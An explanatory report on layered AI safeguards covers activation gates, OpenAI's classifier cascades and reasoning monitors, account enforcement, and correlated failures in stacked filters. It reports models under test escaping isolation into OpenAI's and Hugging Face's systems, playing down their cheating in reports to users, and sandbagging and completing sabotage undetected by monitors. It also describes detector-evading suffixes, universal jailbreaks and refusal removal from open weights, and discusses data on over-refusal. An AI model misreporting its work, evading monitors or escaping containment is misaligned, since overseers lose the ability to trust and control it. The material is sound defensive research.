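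Halting the model works better than steering it when answers are longer. The main tests stopped after 64 tokens. When the researchers let Falcon-Mamba write 256 tokens, the attack success rate rose to 17.5% for prefix injection and 55% for role-play, and most of the steered answers were incoherent. No steering strength they tried gave both coherent text and good protection. Answer length does not affect a halting rule, because the detector reads only the prompt.

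A detector can sometimes carry over to another model, which would reduce retraining. Bosco and Srinivasan transferred Llama's refusal direction to Falcon-Mamba using a rotation that aligned the two models' activations. With a few labelled examples from Falcon-Mamba and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the transferred direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts in a category left out of the examples, compared with 62.8% for a direction learned from the same examples alone.

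### Attackers who target the detector

Bosco and Srinivasan also tested the gate against an adaptive attack on Falcon-Mamba, searching for a suffix that would lower the detector's score. The original detector had caught every harmful prompt in this test, but it caught none once the suffix was added, and the attack success rate rose from 6.7% to 95%.

The suffix worked because the detector averaged scores over all the tokens in the prompt. Long inputs defeated one of Google's probes in a similar way. If five harmful tokens each score 8 and an attacker adds 20 tokens that each score −10, the average is −6.4, which a detector with a threshold of 0 would treat as harmless. The repaired detector gives more weight to tokens with high scores, using the same kind of weights as Anthropic's probe training. With the temperature *τ* set to 1, as in that training, the score in the example stays at almost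 exactly 8. The repaired detector caught every prompt with the suffix, and a new search against it failed after 200 rounds. A lower threshold would also have worked on this suffix, because harmless prompts scored even lower.

In a stronger test on Falcon-Mamba, the attacker used gradients to optimise a suffix through the gate. The detector flagged all 100 prompts, and 1% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 15% without the gate.

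Mistral's gate was less robust. Suffixes optimised against the gate raised the attack success rate from 3.7% to 15.3% over 300 prompts. With the steering permanently on, only 2.3% succeeded, so the suffixes had weakened the detector rather than the steering. On RWKV-6, a published role-play jailbreak cut the detector's hit rate from 100% to zero without any adaptation.

### When anyone can run the weights

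A gate protects a model only while the operator keeps it switched on. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the detector, as with any outside filter. GUARD-SLM, designed for small models on phones and similar devices, can therefore protect an app whose maker controls the software, but not a model that the user installs and runs directly.

A developer could build Bosco and Srinivasan's push into the weights, since it adds the same numbers each time, but without the detector the model would refuse most harmless requests that sound alarming. Circuit breakers suit open release better because they are already part of the weights and need no separate detector.

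Changes to the weights can still be undone. Ordinary refusal training is especially fragile, because someone who has the weights can suppress the refusal direction without further training. When Bosco and Srinivasan removed it from Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 2.5% to 50.5%, compared with 8% when they removed an unrelated direction. On Zamba2 7B, removing a direction transferred from Llama raised the share from 8.9% to 93.3%, compared with 22.8% for an unrelated direction. Bosco and Srinivasan note that people already strip refusals from open models and redistribute the results as "uncensored" versions.

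Circuit breakers resisted a similar attack better. When Zou and colleagues altered Llama 3 8B's activations to suppress refusal, 91.2% of attacks succeeded against the original model and 8.7% against the version with circuit breakers. This suggests the protection does not depend on the refusal direction alone. But the attack targeted refusal rather than the change the circuit breakers made, and Schwinn and Geisler's result shows that a different attack with full access to the model can achieve much more.

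These experiments also left the weights largely as the developer had trained them, but anyone who has the weights can keep training the model. Light fine-tuning may remove circuit breakers as easily as it removes refusal training, since Zou and colleagues installed them by training small adapters, and an attacker might undo them with a similar amount of work. Resistance to jailbreak prompts does not show how much retraining a safeguard can survive. To measure that, a developer would have to fine-tune the protected model on harmful examples and record how soon it began to comply.

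A developer has to add the protection before a model's first release, because people can still use the original Llama 3 after a hardened version comes out. The developer also cannot add a better safeguard later to copies that people already have. Zhang and colleagues' review of threats from generative AI cites Meta's report that downloads of its Llama models had passed one billion by March 2025.

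## Screening in live products by OpenAI and Anthropic

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen every exchange, replace a filter quickly and close the account of a user who repeatedly asks for help with a weapon. In its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, OpenAI describes how it combines these measures.

### Two stages of screening in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets which safeguards a model needs. A model at that level might help people without expertise make and use known biological threats. OpenAI later treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

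With the help of biosecurity experts, OpenAI sorted biological content into three groups. "Weaponization" covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. "High-risk dual use" covers practical help with designing, modifying or growing an agent that can replicate itself, which a vaccine researcher may also need. "Low-risk dual use" covers general scientific explanations. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests in the weaponization group and to avoid detailed, practical help on dual-use topics. It then added a separate screening system:

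1. A fast classifier decides whether a text is about biology. If it isn't, the screening ends there.
2. If it is, a reasoning model decides which of the groups the text belongs to.
3. The system blocks the text if it belongs to a group that the user may not see.

OpenAI's checks cover all of the product's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. They save money by using a cascade, as Anthropic's do, but OpenAI's cheap classifier detects only a topic, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's probe detects harm. The classifier therefore sends a biology student's homework to the reasoning model as readily as a dangerous request. A jailbreak that makes a request look innocent may still leave it recognizable as biology, in which case the reasoning model still checks it.

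OpenAI published results for each component.

| Component | What it has to detect | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology, among all subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Prohibited help, among biology texts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The system blocks a text only if both components flag it, so their combined recall is the product of the two figures:

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.804

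Out of 100 texts the system should block, the topic classifier would miss 4, and the reasoning model would miss about 16 of the remaining 96.

This 80% is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different tests. OpenAI tested the topic classifier on examples that resembled ordinary traffic, and the reasoning model on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. The system therefore probably catches more than 80% of plainly worded requests, but the topic classifier's score does not show how it would handle attempts to disguise biology as another subject.

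A mistaken flag from the topic classifier only wastes some computing time, but one from the reasoning model can leave a user without an answer. More than a third of the texts that the reasoning model flagged in its test were acceptable. This figure does not show what share of legitimate users are refused, because the test contained so many borderline cases. OpenAI said that it had favoured recall over precision and that the system would sometimes block safe uses. Red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety reported 25 cases in which the product seemed needlessly cautious.

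OpenAI also acknowledged that users could sometimes briefly see prohibited information in a summary of the agent's reasoning or in the display of its actions before the system blocked the final answer. The company thought these glimpses were unlikely to contain enough detail to be dangerous.

### Activation classifiers and a second subject

OpenAI extended its screening to cybersecurity in 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. By July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions (Sol, Terra and Luna), the same two-stage design covered both subjects.

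For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that read the main model's activations. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. When the second check corrects a false alarm, the user only has to wait briefly. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model, as Anthropic does with its probes.

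The activation classifiers run alongside the older topic classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the text to the reasoning model. On Sol and Terra, an attacker therefore has to evade several low-compute filters at once to keep a text from reaching the reasoning model.

This time OpenAI published recall figures for the system as a whole, again on a deliberately difficult test.

| Subject | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
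|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The biology figure looks much better than the 80% for ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI used different test cases, so the difference may not mean the filters improved.

The overall figures are higher than those for prompts or answers alone, so an exchange presumably counts as caught if the system flags either part. If the misses on prompts and answers were unrelated, the system would miss about 1.3% of the biology cases and 5.1% of the cybersecurity cases. It actually missed 5.2% and 19.4%, about four times as many. In cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as answers raised the share of cases caught by less than one percentage point.

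OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 GPU hours. OpenAI tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak. Some of the attacks on Anthropic's first classifiers had made the model much less capable, but this one barely reduced its score. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

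The zero applies to one known attack. AISI, which had access to the filters' verdicts and written reasoning, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it received before launch, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

### What the model refuses without the filters

OpenAI trains the model's own refusals separately from the filters so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. The next table shows how five models handled hard biology prompts without filters. It combines figures from the GPT-5.6 card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Lower numbers are better in every column.

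| Model | Unsafe answers, severe requests | Unsafe answers, dual-use requests | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than its predecessor but refused twice as many harmless prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol almost eliminated false refusals but gave somewhat more unsafe answers. These changes look partly like shifts in the refusal threshold, although GPT-5.6 Sol improved far more on harmless prompts than it worsened on dangerous ones. Astra, released in September 2026, did much better on dangerous requests while its false refusals rose by only about one percentage point, so it was better at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones.

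OpenAI chose the prompts to be difficult, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. OpenAI has released more models since Astra, including GPT-6.1 Terra, according to *Deployment safety*, its index of system cards.

### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

OpenAI calls the second stage of its screening a "reasoning monitor" because the monitor reasons before it gives a verdict. Other monitors check the main model's reasoning, which can help detect disguised requests because that reasoning may state the user's apparent aim. For this reason, FAR.AI, which tested ChatGPT Agent before its release, considered such monitoring more robust than checking only the final output. It also warned that the product relied so heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use that this layer could become a single point of failure.

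OpenAI now also uses these monitors to catch harmful actions that no user requested. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards escaped the environment meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that they broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, a filter that looks for dangerous requests would have had little to detect.

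In response, OpenAI began to monitor its most advanced models' reasoning and actions during internal work. The system can alert staff, who can stop the work. OpenAI added a similar system for all public use of Astra that involves tools. It reads the model's reasoning and actions as they happen and intervenes if it detects severe misconduct. OpenAI says this takes significant computing power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, organises the company's safeguards by stage. Researchers isolate models during development, then test and monitor them during internal use. For public release, they add protections against misuse and against misconduct by the model itself. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the monitoring now covers most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools.

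There is good evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps monitors detect misbehavior. AISI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could secretly carry out unwanted actions during a legitimate task. Monitors that saw only its actions were much less reliable than those that also read its reasoning. In another test, AISI gave the model machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets. The model often played down its cheating in its reports to the user, while calling it cheating in its reasoning.

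The method depends on the model continuing to reason openly, which is becoming less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve mathematics problems that take about 3.6 minutes without writing out its reasoning, up from 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it deliberately underperformed on tests without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

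OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and suggests the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If a model can answer a harmful question that way, a monitor can judge only the answer, as an output filter does.

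### Action against accounts

Filters check one exchange at a time. OpenAI also tracks who sends the requests, because it expects that anyone making a biological weapon would need to question the model repeatedly over weeks or months, and each question gives the company another chance to notice.

Suppose that the filters miss 20% of harmful exchanges and that the misses are independent. Someone who needed five harmful answers would then have about a 0.03% chance of getting all five without being flagged. If flags led to no action on accounts, the same person could keep trying until each question got through. However, the misses are not independent under a universal jailbreak, because wording that gets past the filters once will probably get past them again. Universal jailbreaks are therefore OpenAI's main worry in biology, and it pays outside researchers to report them.

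For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI used automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, to find and ban offenders. It also tried to recognise banned people who returned under new accounts, and said it might report extreme cases to the police.

OpenAI tested the process on two days of traffic from the red-teamers. The process sent every active red-teamer to human review, and staff banned their accounts. The test shows that the process works against people who ask for prohibited material all day, but it provides little evidence about whether the process would catch someone who asks one careful question a week, or how often the company bans innocent users.

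By GPT-5.6, OpenAI had a range of milder measures. When an account crosses a risk threshold, an automated system may examine it more closely, and sometimes a person does too. OpenAI can then increase monitoring, apply stricter filters, invite the user to apply for verified access, withdraw the most advanced biology or cybersecurity functions, or suspend or ban the account. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole application.

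With Astra, an account's history can also change how the model itself behaves. OpenAI trained the model with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. In cybersecurity, the stricter boundary rules out most of the dual-use help the model normally gives.

Some checks happen after the conversation ends. OpenAI lists offline detection and disruption of threats as a layer of its cybersecurity protection, alongside refusals and classifiers. A user can spread an attack over several sessions, accounts and products, and this layer can connect the steps even if each looks harmless separately.

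### Security work and verified access

In biology, OpenAI can at least block a small group of requests that have almost no legitimate use. Cybersecurity has fewer such requests. To find out whether a flaw is serious, a defender may need a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and an attacker could use the same code to break in.

OpenAI decides which cybersecurity requests to allow mainly by the scale of the work, how independently the model acts and the target. Ordinary users can ask the model to teach them about security, debug software or help them look for vulnerabilities in code. OpenAI prohibits developing advanced malware for indiscriminate use, and running long autonomous searches for flaws combined with attacks on other people's live systems. The filters also block users without verified access from running large-scale autonomous searches for flaws or developing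 attacks that chain several exploits.

A model often cannot determine from a conversation who owns the target. Anyone can claim to have the owner's permission, and the model has no reliable way to check. An instruction hierarchy or a segment embedding does not help, because each only marks the claim as coming from the user. The developer has to verify the user's identity outside the conversation.

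OpenAI does this through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals verify their identity, and organisations apply on behalf of their teams. In return, they get more help with work such as confirming vulnerabilities, analysing malware and testing patches in systems they are authorised to work on. OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable models.

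The last requirement reflects a new risk, that an attacker who cannot persuade the model may try to take over the account of somebody the company trusts. OpenAI lists such stolen identities among the threats for Astra. Verification changes what an attacker has to fake, but it protects only as well as the identity checks and the security of members' accounts allow.

OpenAI lets vetted institutions get detailed answers to dual-use biology questions, but not help with weapons. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a separate model for biological research that only qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners may use.

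Verified access can remove many false refusals. OpenAI tested Daybreak Blue, a verified-access arrangement for defenders, on finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities, and both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra completed all of the tasks. However, OpenAI first offered it to a limited set of organisations, and most people who do security work use the ordinary product.

### The dispute over false refusals

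In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that every refusal sends a security analyst back to doing the work by hand, and that the lost time can be harmful during an attack. His main example is the break-in at Hugging Face. The company's usual hosted model refused to help investigate, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model with fewer restrictions. The switch delayed its response.

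Hugging Face could switch because hosting open models is its business. Bianco points out that most security teams lack the skills to do the same in a crisis. Attackers can choose an open model that does not refuse them, or remove the refusals from one that does. Bianco argues that open models now reason nearly as well as hosted ones, so defenders who use hosted models accept restrictions for little extra ability. He says the newest hosted models, such as Anthropic's Fable, have even tighter restrictions. He advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready.

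One incident does not show how common such refusals are, and Bianco does not say how long the delay lasted. The case is still striking because the request was plainly defensive and the victim was a well-known company. Verified access would help only if the company had arranged it before the attack.

The developers answer that the same abilities would also help attackers, and that the danger grows with each model. In July 2026 OpenAI still judged that broad access to dual-use abilities did more good than harm. It reasoned that its models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on well-protected systems without help.

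That reasoning was harder to apply to Astra, OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In one test, it found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, wrote a working exploit that gave it greater privileges on the machine. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, solved 34.

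Such a large gain in two months weakens Bianco's argument, which he published nine days before Astra's release. An attacker using an open model even slightly behind the newest ones would be much less capable, so restricting the newest models can still limit what attackers can do. His argument is stronger for everyday work such as examining logs or explaining malware. An open model was good enough for Hugging Face's investigation, so refusing that request on a hosted service gave the public little protection.

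OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. It calls action against accounts "a coarse tool" in a field where the same work can serve attack or defence, and says its systems may flag some valuable defensive uses. It says it is expanding verified access for this reason.

### Anthropic's decision to hold back new models

A developer that does not trust its filters can also delay the model, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

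In the essay, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei says that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its "misuse classifiers". The company had found that these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei does not single out cybersecurity, although Johnson places the decision after a summer in which models from several companies had broken out of their test environments.

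Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. Johnson reports a six-week delay for the company's latest model, and Amodei said the delay could be longer if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. According to the passage about misuse classifiers, general release is paused until the classifiers are good enough, with no set end date.

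OpenAI, by contrast, judged that Astra's refusals, filters, monitors and action against accounts were together sufficient for a public launch, and it reserved the most sensitive abilities for verified users. These decisions are not evidence of which company has the better filters, because each company applied its own standard to its own models.

Amodei's wording ties the standard to the model's abilities, so a filter can become inadequate even if its accuracy stays the same. A filter that misses 5% of attacks will miss the same 5% when the company puts a stronger model behind it, but each miss will give the attacker more capable help.

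## Whether stacked safeguards fail together

OpenAI launched Astra because it judged that several safeguards together were sufficient. A stack of safeguards protects less the more often its layers miss the same attacks, and testing each layer separately cannot measure how often that happens.

### The arithmetic of layering

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, 1% of attacks (10% of 10%) get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get past both, and the second filter adds no protection.

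Most pairs probably fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the share of attacks that get past both:

*P*(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the filters' errors. With miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the result is

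0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055

or 5.5%. The second filter still stops almost half of what gets past the first, but the pair misses more than five times as many attacks as an independent pair would. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, to 1.9%.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 appear to imply much higher correlations between the checks on prompts and on answers, about 0.39 for biology and 0.82 for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity figure is close to its maximum, which is 0.87 rather than 1 because the two checks have different miss rates.

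Two filters can miss the same attacks even if they have nothing in common, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose each filter catches every attack except a difficult 20%, and each independently misses half of those. Each filter then misses 10% of all attacks, and 5% get past both. If their misses were independent across all attacks, only 1% would get past both.

### Filters that check the surface of the text

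Some of the cheapest layers ignore what a prompt means and check only whether its text looks statistically normal. The best-known measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict:

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σₜ log *P*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens))

where *n* is the number of tokens and *P* is the probability that the model gave each token *x*ₜ before reading it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Random-looking strings, such as the suffixes that gradient-based attacks produce, often score above 1,000.

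Averaging over a long prompt can hide the high perplexity of a short suffix. If 90 ordinary tokens each have a probability of 1 in 20 and a suffix of ten strange tokens each have a probability of 1 in 5,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 35. A windowed filter scores short stretches separately, and would give the last ten tokens a score of 5,000.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a plain and a windowed perplexity filter on five small models. Both filters caught at least 99% of prompts with an optimised suffix. When the attacker also tried to keep perplexity low, most attacks got past the plain filter, but only about 20% got past the windowed one. The plain filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary prompts, and the windowed one flagged 8.9%. Code, web addresses and mathematics are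 likely causes of these false alarms because they naturally have high perplexity, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out.

A perplexity filter has nothing to detect in a jailbreak written in fluent language. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested such a filter on 100 fluent jailbreaks, using six models and five thresholds. It flagged none in 3,000 trials.

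Another surface filter measures the average number of characters per token. Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, have single tokens for common words but break unfamiliar strings into short pieces. In an example from *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), GPT-4o's tokeniser splits 613 characters of English into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. The same passage in a simple cipher takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. With a threshold of about 2.9 for that tokeniser, the filter distinguished encoded text from ordinary English with more than 99% accuracy.

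A filter that measures characters per token can help when a guard cannot decode a prompt that the main model can, because the filter only has to detect that the text is encoded. Chinese and Arabic also produce few characters per token, so Zychlinski and Kainan use a second tokeniser to avoid mistaking them for encoded text.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak refusal training:

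- a windowed perplexity filter
- a statistic that looks for abnormal tokens without using a model
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which checks both the prompt and the answer
- a linear probe on a middle layer of Vicuna
- a linear probe on an early layer
- a system message that primes the model to refuse
- a "perturbation aggregator", which runs four copies of the prompt with some characters changed and returns an answer from the majority, either refusals or compliant answers

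They set the threshold of each surface filter and probe so that it would block 1% of a set of ordinary instructions. They then attacked the safeguards with 100 harmful requests, using an automated search that put each request into fluent text and adapted it to the safeguard under attack. They ran each search three times.

The study separates three easily confused questions. The first is whether the same harmful requests get past each safeguard when the attacker can write a new prompt for each. The second is whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which the formula above describes. The third is how often an attacker succeeds against the whole stack.

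When the attacker could write new prompts, most of the apparent overlap in the safeguards' failures came from some requests being easier to get answered, not from weaknesses shared by particular safeguards. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlations between failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two separate searches against Vicuna with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair exceeded that by more than 0.026, which is well within the variation between runs. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how easily each request succeeded against the unguarded model, the average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

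The researchers tested the safeguards on the same 800 prompts, collected from all the searches. The perplexity filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them. The token statistic blocked 7, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786.

With either the perplexity filter or the early-layer probe in place, the model gave harmful answers to 73.5% of the prompts. If the two safeguards failed independently, both would fail on 0.735 × 0.735, or 54%, of the prompts. Both actually failed on 73.5%, so their failures had a correlation of exactly 1. The failures matched because neither safeguard did anything, and the attacker was in effect facing the unguarded model both times. An analyst who computed only the correlation could easily conclude that the safeguards detect the same things, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the unguarded model on the same prompts.

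The next table gives each safeguard's results when attacked alone and its false refusals. In the second attack, a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. This attack made about one-thirtieth as many attempts as the first, so its success rates should be lower. Searches against a safeguard started with prompts developed against the unguarded model, which explains why some success rates are slightly higher with a safeguard than without one.

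| Safeguard | Success of first attack | Success of second attack | False refusals, matched prompts | False refusals, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% | 16% |
| Perplexity filter | 72% | 24% | 8% | 16% |
| Token statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% | 17% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% | 25% |
| Refusal-priming message | 75% | 7% | 39% | 86% |
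| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% | 35% |

The guard model was the only strong defence against the first attack but offered little protection against the second. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the rewriting attacker made the request look harmless, while the first attack left recognisable framing around it. The refusal-priming message did nothing against the first attack, but the second attack succeeded least often when that message was in place. A developer who tested with only one attack would have kept a different safeguard depending on which attack it was.

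The perplexity filter's success depended just as much on the type of attack. The filter blocked every prompt with a random-looking suffix but none of the fluent prompts. The middle-layer probe also blocked none of the fluent prompts, though it blocked 89% of the plainly worded harmful requests.

### Attacking the whole stack

The guard model stopped so many of the first attacks that the other six safeguards could add little. The full stack let through 2.3%, compared with 3.0% for the guard alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

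Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked a stack without the guard. Multiplying the attack success rates for its six safeguards individually gives about 14%, but 57.3% of attacks on the stack succeeded. Multiplication was unlikely to predict the result because all six rates include Vicuna's own resistance, which stopped 26% of the attacks without any safeguard. The strongest safeguard alone let through 64.7% of attacks, so adding the other five lowered attack success by only about 7 percentage points.

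The researchers made a better prediction by counting the requests that had succeeded against all six safeguards when each was tested alone. This gave 47.3%, still ten points too low. They attribute the gap to the safeguards interacting when combined.

Chance probably explains part of the gap too. In the prediction, a request counted as stopped if any of the six separate searches happened to fail, even if no safeguard had blocked it. A similar gap appeared when only the perplexity filter and the token statistic were combined, although they rarely acted. The predicted attack success rate for that pair was 65%, and the actual rate was 72%. Either way, testing the safeguards separately made the stack look safer than it was.

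On Llama 2 7B, which has stronger refusal training, the six-part stack let through 6.3% of attacks, against a predicted 1.3%. The strongest safeguard in the stack let through 5.3% on its own. The attack succeeded too rarely on this model to give reliable correlations. This is a general difficulty with the method, which works best when the safeguards are weak.

Both models are small and were already old when studied, and the attacks all used a single exchange. The results are better evidence about how to test stacked safeguards than about how well current commercial ones perform.

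### How false refusals combine

A stack that blocks a request whenever any layer flags it refuses at least as often as its strictest layer, and usually more often. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this with 100 harmless prompts written to match the harmful ones in topic, and with 400 from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts for testing over-refusal. Both sets are much harder to classify correctly than ordinary traffic.

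With either surface filter, Vicuna refused 8% of the matched prompts, the same rate as without any safeguards, so the filters caused no additional false refusals. The guard model and the middle-layer probe each raised the rate to 26%, and the priming message raised it to 39%. The probe reached 26% even though the researchers had set its threshold to block only 1% of ordinary instructions. A threshold that works for general traffic can therefore be much too strict for people who ask about sensitive subjects.

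| Estimate for all seven safeguards | Matched prompts | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts refused by at least one safeguard alone | 60% | 90% |
| Prediction if the refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| Assembled stack | 83% | 99.5% |

The first row is lower than the second because the safeguards often refused the same harmless prompts when tested separately. This overlap is an advantage for harmless prompts, but a developer would want the safeguards to catch different attacks. Some of the overlap comes from counting Vicuna's own refusals seven times. Counting them once lowers the independent prediction for the matched prompts from 81% to about 68%.

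The full stack lost even this advantage, refusing 23 matched prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. The priming message and the perturbation aggregator both change what the model writes, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes separately. On OR-Bench, the full stack answered only 2 of the 400 harmless prompts.

### Removing a layer and replacing it

In a cascade, a later layer's contribution also depends on which inputs the earlier layers pass to it. Developers often measure that contribution by switching the layer off and counting how many decisions change. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) show in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* that this method can be misleading. Their example is BARBICAN, a gateway their group built to stop prompt injections from reaching an AI agent's tools.

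BARBICAN compares each input with fixed patterns and known types of attack, and sends borderline cases to a small classifier. If the classifier can't resolve a case, the gateway normally blocks it. The researchers ran 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, through the gateway and changed the classifier in several ways.

| Change | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Classifier removed, borderline inputs passed on as allowed | 674 |
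| Classifier removed, borderline inputs left unresolved | 135 |
| Classifier removed, borderline inputs treated as attacks | 12 |
| Verdict fixed at "malicious" | 12 |
| Verdict fixed at "benign" | 140 |
| Classifier replaced with a stronger one | 16 |
| Stronger classifier used in the earlier stage that compares inputs with known attacks | 1,015 |

The first three rows all describe removing the same classifier. They differ because removing a layer also requires deciding what happens to the inputs it would have classified. Replacing the layer, even with a fixed output, leaves the rest of the system in place, so any change in the results comes from the layer's classifications.

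The classifier's verdicts hardly mattered. Replacing them with a fixed "malicious" verdict for every borderline input changed only 12 outcomes, all for the better. Of the 7,453 inputs that reached the classifier, 96.8% were attacks. The gateway's release rules were also so strict that a "benign" verdict could let through only 152 of these inputs, all attacks.

No classifier in that position could have made more correct decisions than the fixed "malicious" verdict. The stronger classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, correctly classified 202 borderline inputs as harmless, but the gateway blocked them anyway. In the earlier stage, the same model caught more attacks and caused fewer false alarms, because the gateway used its scores to help decide which inputs to block or send on.

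The effect does not occur in every cascade. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also built one from public classifiers. Its release rules were looser, and nearly half of the inputs that reached its second stage were attacks. The second classifier made 972 more correct decisions than a fixed "malicious" verdict, and removing the classifier and fixing its verdict had effects of similar size.

BARBICAN is a single system, and the group's own software generated about 82% of the test prompts, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. The measurement problem is probably common, though. The researchers surveyed 19 layered defences. For 16 of them, a layer's contribution was measured by removing or isolating components, and for none by replacing the layer's verdict with a constant. A developer who reports that a layer stops a certain number of attacks should also report what happened to its traffic when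 the layer was off.

### Choosing layers that use different signals

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on which layers to combine. It tested filters that check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One layer was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the filters should have blocked.

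Two judges, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, each missed 10.5% of these actions. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The rule layer missed 13.4%, but it and Opus missed the same action in only 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

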